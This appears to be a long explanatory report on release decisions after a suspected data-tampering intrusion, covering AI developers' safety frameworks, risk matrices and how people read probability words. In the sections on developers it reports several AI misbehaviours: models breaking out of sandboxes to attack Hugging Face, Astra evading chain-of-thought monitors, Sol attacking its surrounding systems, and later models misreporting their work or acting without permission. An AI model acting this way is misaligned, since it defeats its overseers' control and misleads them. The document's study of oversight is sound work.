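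| The offline copy was connected to the network during the intrusion | Keeps the restrictions and looks for an older copy |
| Staff find a wrong payment that they can't explain | Stops the assistant and investigates |

The threshold of 0.5 per cent is deliberately lower than the break-even of 0.83 per cent. Caputo and colleagues recommend such safety buffers so that a measurement error doesn't put a system in too low a risk category, with larger buffers where measurement is poorer.

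The table does not cover the possibility that the intruder deleted logs. Discovering this would raise the top of the range to 15.6 per cent, which is still below the 22.5 per cent at which retraining becomes cheaper. The restrictions would stay in place unless the discovery also cast doubt on the payment software or led the panel to raise its starting estimates.

Three of these findings require the insurer to stop the assistant, so the insurer needs to test before release that it can. The person on duty would withdraw the assistant's payment credentials, and engineers would confirm that the payment software rejects its instructions and that no payments remain in a queue. Claims staff would then handle a full day's 1,000 claims without the assistant. The insurer should run the test at a weekend, without the engineer who designed the off switch, and record how long it takes to stop the assistant.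 Under the restrictions, each day of delay in stopping a tampered assistant could cost another $200,000.

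## How AI developers and regulators handle unresolved security risk

Unlike the insurer, developers of the most capable AI models often can't put even rough numbers on their risks, because the harm they worry about has never happened. Some use a simpler rule: if they can't rule out a danger, they apply the safeguards they would need if it were real.

### Treating a danger as present

When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it added stricter protections against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to need these protections, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It kept testing the model after adding them.

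Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model rated High, meaning that it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For a model rated Critical, meaning that it could open up new routes to severe harm, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the agent had reached that level. In February 2026, it took the same precaution in cybersecurity for the first time, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

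The rule makes sense when one possible mistake is much more harmful than the other. An unnecessary safeguard uses computing power and annoys some users, while leaving out a necessary one might help somebody build a weapon.

These ratings concern what a model can do, not whether somebody tampered with it, and the rule applies only partly to tampering. Taken literally, it would cover every AI system, because nobody can rule out tampering completely. The insurer therefore has to choose a probability below which it treats tampering as ruled out, and it does so by setting a 0.5 per cent threshold for lifting the restrictions.

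The safeguards also differ. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, programs that screen its inputs and outputs. If an intruder altered the training data, the model may fail to refuse such requests, which is another reason for the insurer to rely on protections outside the model, such as the payment limit.

Ignoring the probability of tampering can also be expensive. If the insurer treated tampering as certain, it would retrain the assistant. At its actual estimate of 0.2 to 7.1 per cent, retraining costs about $0.6 million to $0.9 million more on average than a restricted release. A developer can justify paying extra if doing so might prevent a catastrophe. The insurer has less reason to pay extra, but it can still choose affordable controls that would be adequate if tampering had occurred.

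The two kinds of doubt are most alike when a model may be hiding what it can do. Anthropic's sketches of possible safety cases describe a hypothetical model that may be able to underperform deliberately in tests and undermine monitoring. Its developers may have circumstantial evidence that it isn't deceptive, but that evidence isn't conclusive. As with a backdoor, good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

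### OpenAI's decisions after the July intrusion

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, the company first had to decide which research could safely continue. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

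OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring, which had previously focused on the work it considered riskiest.

On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for an unreleased model, Astra. A model meets that threshold if it can do either of two things:

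- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had only expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests as evidence, but it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It said Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's technical report, notes that at least one model in the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems belonged to the Astra class, though it was not the version meant for the public.

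By 18 August the two-week pause had ended, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs provided more evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. It had also adopted a version of the "cannot rule out" rule for daily use. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

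OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the requirements in general terms but gives no test results for the restarted run, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence for restarting was.

The same document confirmed Astra's Critical rating, 25 days after the first warning. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected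 browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested on its safeguards. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could be tempted to abandon in order to attack the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. These results support the claim that Astra was safer than Sol, but other safeguards would still need to stop the 8.5 per cent of hacking requests that Astra did not refuse.

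The release began on 3 September, and OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI disclosed an important remaining uncertainty in its *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the release. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Part of that difference could reflect missed cases, because the number of flags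 depends on the monitor's detection rate as well as on how often the model misbehaves.

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the new flaws they found. These tests are better evidence of security than a completed list of improvements, because the escape attempts could have succeeded or failed. However, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the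 reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

While that pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to her fuller explanation in the Wall Street Journal, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done for users, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to keep the same base model and train it further. Like the insurer's plan to retrain from an earlier copy, this works only if the starting point is sound.

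OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to its safety documentation, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had also found it easier to trick into giving forbidden answers, and adjusted its refusals in response. The company therefore shelved one model with regressions and released another. Outsiders can't tell whether both models were held to the same standard unless OpenAI publishes how large a regression it will accept.

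OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release, and concludes that frontier models should be trained without live internet access. Stricter reviews have not eliminated the risk, however. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI and Anthropic employees, some unreleased models are harder to control and may never reach the public.

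### What current instruments require

OpenAI could choose what evidence to publish about most of these decisions, but some rules require a written justification. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most powerful models. Developers that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, in numbers or words, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk.

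Those criteria must include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, safeguards that may fail and abilities that may emerge later. The insurer's 0.5 per cent threshold includes a similar margin. If the developer judges the risks acceptable and proceeds, it must tell the EU's AI Office in writing why, and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. It must also send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning of it.

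OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The July intrusion showed why internal use matters, since the models involved were running inside OpenAI's research environment.

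METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in an early edition that all three developers' policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3 of Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, weakened that commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. It relies more on regular risk reports describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards it has and how much risk it thinks remains. Readers can challenge that reasoning, but an unfavourable report doesn't automatically stop a release.

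US federal agencies have a longer-established procedure for deciding whether to run computer systems that still have weaknesses. Before a system goes into use, a senior official reads its security plan, the assessors' findings and a list of unfixed weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official then grants or refuses an authorisation to operate. Granting it means accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf, and the official can't delegate that decision. The authorisation may include conditions and an expiry date, and new information about a threat can lead the official to reconsider it.

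This procedure fits the insurer's decision best because it lets a system run with known gaps while making one person accountable for them. The insurer's 30-day release, with payment limits and an expiry date, is close to a conditional authorisation. But the procedure doesn't specify how much doubt about training data the official should accept, and the EU Code and Anthropic's policy don't set a figure either.

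### Arguments for and against safety cases

A safety case is a more demanding form of written justification. Its writer starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used this method.

Suppose the insurer claims that a tampered assistant can't wrongly pay out more than $4 million before staff notice. This is true only if the payment software enforces the $200,000 daily limit, the intruder had no way to change that software, and the finance team checks payments at least every 20 days. The risk owner can ask for evidence of each condition. If the insurer made the broader claim that nobody had altered the training examples, it would have no evidence for the 14 unlogged days. The main advantage of a safety case is that it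 exposes gaps like this before the decision, so the insurer can make a narrower claim that it can support.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough. The paper excludes companies that, like the insurer, build products on other developers' models. The insurer can still use the format, but it can't supply evidence about pretraining that only the original developer has.

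The July intrusion illustrates Ziosi and colleagues' objection that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may give false assurance. Before July 2026, OpenAI relied on sandboxes, restricted environments meant to contain its models, and did not monitor every run that used tools. A safety case written that June could have included detailed evidence for the sandboxes and the monitoring and still left out the way the agents escaped. The objection is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof that a system is safe, but it applies less strongly to a claim that the payment software will cap a loss whatever the assistant does.

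OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They therefore would not by themselves answer the insurer's question about whether to release.

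Some of the guidelines would still help after an intrusion. OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite, so investigators can trust them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's output, for example to create training data or grade other models, so that they can remove its effects. The insurer needs the same kind of record to find out which versions of its assistant learned from altered examples.

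### Commercial pressure and outside review

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that will lose money if deployment is delayed. OpenAI has acknowledged that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It proposes common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

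Developers sometimes delay models despite pressure to release them. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models and a six-week delay in training its next one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the delays were costly and that no particular security or safety risk had prompted the training delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he also used the essay to call for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. Such testing would make careful assessment depend less on one company's willingness to pay for it.

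Internal checks can help. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes review by a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee at OpenAI, and by several internal councils at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's training guidelines would go further by letting each of several senior managers veto a training run and making the safety case part of the performance reviews of those responsible. This would give managers a personal reason to take the safety case seriously, but they would still have an interest in the company's success.

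An outside reviewer can ask whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues for this kind of accountability, although Redwood has an interest in such reviews because it offers to do them. There is practical evidence that outside reviews work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot review in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood reported in October also show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's monitoring.

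How much outside investigators can find depends on their access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident, instead of the two they had planned. OpenAI invited them back twice because earlier data had limitations, according to the full report as quoted in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work and disclosed whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. These are good signs of independence, but the investigators still needed OpenAI's permission to return.

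On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer reviews by the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each has its own subject; Apollo, for example, is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data. The reviews initially cover training and internal use, so they aren't an independent check on every release decision.

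OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside assessors access equivalent to an employee's. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such reviews exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

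The publication terms matter as much as the access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Such a disclosure keeps readers from mistaking a restricted review for a complete one, though it doesn't give them the missing evidence.

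The insurer could set better terms for the outside review at little cost. The risk owner, rather than the team that built the assistant, should choose the reviewer and agree on the scope. The reviewer should be free to question any engineer, widen the search if the evidence points elsewhere, and report directly to the risk owner. The fee should be the same whether the reviewer recommends release or delay.

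## How non-technical readers understand risk ratings, probability words and ranges

An outside reviewer can confirm that the insurer's reasoning is sound, but the risk owner, who may have no technical training, still has to understand the result before accepting the risk. The assessor could present the result as a coloured cell on a grid, a word such as "unlikely", or a range of percentages, all of which people can misread.

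### The likelihood–impact matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The assessor picks a band for each, and the cell where the two bands meet gives the rating. Suppose the insurer uses the bands below and multiplies the two band numbers to get a score. Scores up to 6 are green, 8 to 12 are amber, and 15 or more are red.

| Band | Likelihood | Impact |
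|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below $100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | $100,000–$1 million |
| 3 | 1–5% | $1 million–$10 million |
| 4 | 5–20% | $10 million–$100 million |
| 5 | Above 20% | Above $100 million |

Organisations use risk matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to road building, and national and international standards have encouraged their use. But in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found little research that rigorously tests whether they improve decisions.

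Cox also showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. On the insurer's grid, a 4.5 per cent chance of losing $90 million falls in likelihood band 3 and impact band 4, so it scores 12 and is amber. A 6 per cent chance of losing $11 million scores 16 and is red. But the expected loss is $4.05 million for the amber risk and only $0.66 million for the red one, so a leader who dealt with red risks first would start with the smaller one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks an example of Cox's in which a matrix ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

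Matrices also lose detail. In the insurer's red cell where both bands are 4, the expected loss can be anywhere from $0.5 million (5 per cent of $10 million) to $20 million (20 per cent of $100 million), so two risks with the same score can differ by a factor of 40. The amber cell beside it, with likelihood band 3, covers expected losses from $0.1 million to $5 million. These ranges overlap, so the colours can't show which of two risks is larger. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, cites Cox's estimate that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent.

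The claims assistant does not fit into one cell. The likelihood range for tampering, 0.2 to 7.1 per cent, crosses three bands. The possible loss under full release also crosses three, from the $200,000 that a small fraud ring might steal to the reasonable worst case of $40 million. Together they cover nine of the 25 cells, which include all three colours:

| Impact | Likelihood 0.1–1% | Likelihood 1–5% | Likelihood 5–20% |
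|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million–$100 million | 8, amber | 12, amber | 16, red |
| $1 million–$10 million | 6, green | 9, amber | 12, amber |
| $100,000–$1 million | 4, green | 6, green | 8, amber |

When an assessor has to mark just one of the matrix's nine cells, the risk owner may mistake that choice for a finding. The assessor is also likely to choose the amber cell in the middle, because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. A *Journal of Petroleum Technology* review of 30 oil-industry papers that promote risk matrices lists this "centering bias" among the matrices' known flaws.

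The grid can also make restrictions look pointless. A restricted release cuts the worst-case loss from $40 million to $4 million, which moves the risk down one row. In the middle column the score falls from 12 to 9, and the colour stays amber. A leader who looked only at the colour would think the insurer was spending $300,000 for no benefit.

Talbot values risk matrices because they produce timely results in a workshop, keep the participants on track and get them to discuss the risks. He considers this discussion sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings, and he agrees with Cox's conclusion that people should use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them.

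Julian Talbot objects that Cox's only table of consequences is a poor example and that the paper has no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would help different assessors choose the same band for the same risk, but they would not prevent the reversal described above, which happened on a grid with exact limits for nearly every band.

The defence therefore holds when people use a matrix to sort many risks quickly, each estimate fits in one cell, and somebody rechecks the risks near a boundary. The insurer's security team could reasonably use a matrix to decide which of 30 possible consequences of the intrusion to investigate first. The release decision is different because it involves comparing several options for a single risk whose size is very uncertain.

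### What people mean by "possible"

Replacing the grid with a sentence creates other problems. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had thought the phrase meant an attack was much less likely than that.

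Kent then asked the other members of the board. Their estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent. They had agreed on the words without noticing that they disagreed about the probability.

Kent and a colleague tried to give such words fixed meanings. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then set just five levels of odds and matched phrases to them. "Probable" meant about 75 per cent, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7 per cent, give or take 5. Kent also wanted writers to use "possible" only for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to put an adjective before it.

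Some colleagues resisted, and Kent called them the "poets". He admitted that they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however hard the writer works at it. He gave up on printing his table in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages in two of its major product lines.

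Writers can also benefit from vague words. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments on how people communicate numerical estimates. In one, participants described the probabilities of abstract events to readers online. In the other, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. In both, people used words strategically when they wanted to persuade. An assessor who privately favoured delay could likewise call a 7.1 per cent chance of tampering "a real danger", and nobody could prove the description wrong.

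An assessor who describes a probability in words may give advice without meaning to. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. For example, a probability of 7 per cent could be described as "There is some chance that the intruder altered the data", which sounds like a reason to wait, or as "It is unlikely that the intruder altered the data", which sounds like a reason to go ahead. Numbers are therefore better for an insurer that wants to keep its estimate separate from its recommendation.

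Using numbers does not always make a writer more credible. Collins and Mandel found that when an event forecast as unlikely happened, people judged forecasters more credible if they had used numbers rather than words, but when it did not happen, the forecasters who had used words were judged more credible. For events forecast as likely, the format made no difference.

### Words, numbers or both

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses seven phrases with defined meanings, such as "virtually certain" for a probability above 99 per cent. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether ordinary readers understand these phrases as the panel intends. In their first experiment, according to Dialogue Earth, 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports.

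Mandel and Irwin (2021) describe the study's design in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. One group saw only the phrases, a second could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and a third saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The volunteers gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of what each phrase meant. Those who saw the numbers in the sentences came closest to the intended meaning.

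Budescu's team later repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27 per cent of about 10,000 people understood the phrases as the panel meant them. When people saw numbers alongside the phrases, the figure rose to 40 per cent. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale, so people underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. If the insurer's assessor wrote that tampering was "very unlikely", readers would probably think it more likely than the assessor meant.

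Budescu (2016) advised the panel to print a range beside each phrase and to let authors narrow it when the data allow, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". The phrase may no longer be useful once the range is there.

Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. The participants looked at NATO's table of probability terms, in which "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 per cent. They then read an invented intelligence forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave each group the probability as a word, a range, or both. Participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The table shows the results for the 902 people who had seen NATO's full table with its numbers.

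| Format of the forecast | Best estimates within NATO's range |
|---|---|
| Word only | 40% |
| Word and range | 69% |
| Range only | 69% |

Adding the word to the range made no measurable difference. Participants who saw only words gave median answers close to 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had seen the definitions moments earlier. About 11 per cent of them gave roughly 50 per cent as their best estimate and left no gap between their lowest and highest estimates, so the word apparently had no numerical meaning for them. Only 0.3 per cent of each group that saw numbers answered this way.

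Mandel and Irwin also gave some participants a version of NATO's table without the numbers. Participants who saw the numbers did better on only one of three measures of understanding. An assessor who defines a matrix's bands in an appendix should therefore not expect the definitions to help readers much.

Ranges do not guarantee understanding either, since 31 per cent of the people who saw one gave a best estimate outside it. The experiment tested only ranges of 10 to 40 and 60 to 90 per cent, so it is weak evidence about how people would read a range of 0.2 to 7.1 per cent.

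### Fixed scales for likelihood

Intelligence agencies still use probability words but have given them fixed meanings. US agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), which is Intelligence Community Directive 203 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

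| US directive | UK yardstick |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
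| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. It used academic research to choose terms and ranges that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

These scales don't suit the insurer's estimate of 0.2 to 7.1 per cent. On the US scale, 0.2 per cent is below the lowest band and 7.1 per cent is "very unlikely". On the UK yardstick, 0.2 per cent is a "remote chance" and 7.1 per cent falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely".

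More seriously, "remote chance" covers probabilities on both sides of the break-even point of 0.83 per cent. It describes a 0.3 per cent chance of tampering, at which full release has the lower expected cost, and a 4 per cent chance, at which restricted release does. A reader who understood the phrase exactly as PHIA intends still could not tell which option it supported. The insurer therefore needs numbers when a small probability comes with a large possible loss. The scales work better for questions such as whether a country will hold an election, where the probability could lie anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

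### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Both scales cover likelihood only, and analysts report their confidence separately. PHIA defines confidence as how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood estimate is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them.

This confusion could easily affect the insurer's decision. "We have low confidence that the intruder altered the data" might mean that tampering is improbable, or that the evidence about it is poor. Both are true in the insurer's case. The low probability is a reason to release the assistant, but the poor evidence is a reason to be careful about relying on that probability.

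British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The insurer's assessor could attribute low confidence to the missing logs and the experts' disagreement, and add that comparing the training data with the offline copy would raise it.

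The distinction has not always worked in practice. NIU, a US university for intelligence staff, lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it, and reports that the distinction still confuses analysts and their readers. An organisation that adopts the two terms therefore has to explain them in every report, since few of its executives will remember the definitions from the last one.

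### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

An assessor may hesitate to give leaders a wide range for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether that fear is justified, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

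In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant.

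The researchers then pooled the four online experiments. The table shows how much trust changed, in standard deviations, compared with no mention of uncertainty.

| How the text stated uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Range around a central figure | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

By the usual conventions, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. The range therefore reduced trust in the source almost not at all, while the vague sentence reduced trust noticeably, especially trust in the number. An assessor who replaces a range with "there is some uncertainty" to spare the reader will probably lower the reader's trust more than the range would have.

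In an experiment with 1,200 people and eight formats, adding the word "estimated" did not change how uncertain people thought a number was. A range around a central figure did not significantly lower their trust in the number, but a range without one, like the insurer's 0.2 to 7.1 per cent, lowered it by roughly a third of a standard deviation. This is a reason to add a best estimate, although an arbitrary midpoint might lead people to trust the number more than they should.

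In an experiment with 877 people, van der Bles and colleagues found that participants noticed uncertainty but not how much there was. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain they thought the number was. The researchers suspect that readers could not judge whether a range was wide without context. The insurer's risk owner may also see nothing remarkable in a range of 0.2 to 7.1 per cent until somebody explains that the best option at 0.2 per cent is different from the best option at 7.1 per cent.

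The fourth experiment used a sample representative of the UK population and a more divisive subject, migration. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty much as everyone else did. On the BBC website, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, with or without "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain and had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

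Stating uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the experiments. The results therefore support giving a range because it is accurate and has little downside, but not as a way to gain readers' trust.

Later work mostly agrees. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) extended the research to the COVID-19 pandemic with an international survey experiment of 10,519 people. In a later version of the paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, they report that a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the information in both studies, and lowered it more than a range did. It lowered trust in the source in only one study. They advise against replacing a known range with a general remark that some uncertainty exists.

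*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* notes that many earlier studies also found no effect on trust. It suggests the results may be mixed because admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. In one study it cites, 66 per cent of participants thought a source more honest for discussing uncertainty.

The results of these experiments are more relevant to the insurer's probability of tampering than to its forecast of losses, because whether the intruder altered the examples is a fact about the past, as unemployment figures are. But readers may find the insurer's range harder to accept than the unemployment range, because it describes the probability of a single event rather than a measured quantity and rests partly on judgement. Van der Bles and colleagues also caution that they studied only people in the UK and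 avoided highly emotional subjects, such as a reader's own health.

### Executives and boards as readers

Most of the readers in these experiments were members of the public, and none of the experiments tested how a company's board reads a report on a security breach. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* is closer to that situation because it studies senior decision-makers who receive intelligence produced with the help of AI. Their technical knowledge of AI varied greatly, and they were more willing to trust an AI-assisted finding when a source that did not use AI supported it. The insurer's leaders might likewise give more weight to the comparison with the offline copy than to the model scan, even if the scan had the better detection rate.

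Insurance executives are probably better with numbers than the average person, but this may help them only slightly. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, more numerate people came closer to the intended meaning, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2 on each measure. The people who answered 50 per cent were no less numerate than the rest. Experience does not reliably prevent misunderstanding either. The members of Kent's board were professionals who had worked on the text themselves, yet they disagreed about what it meant.

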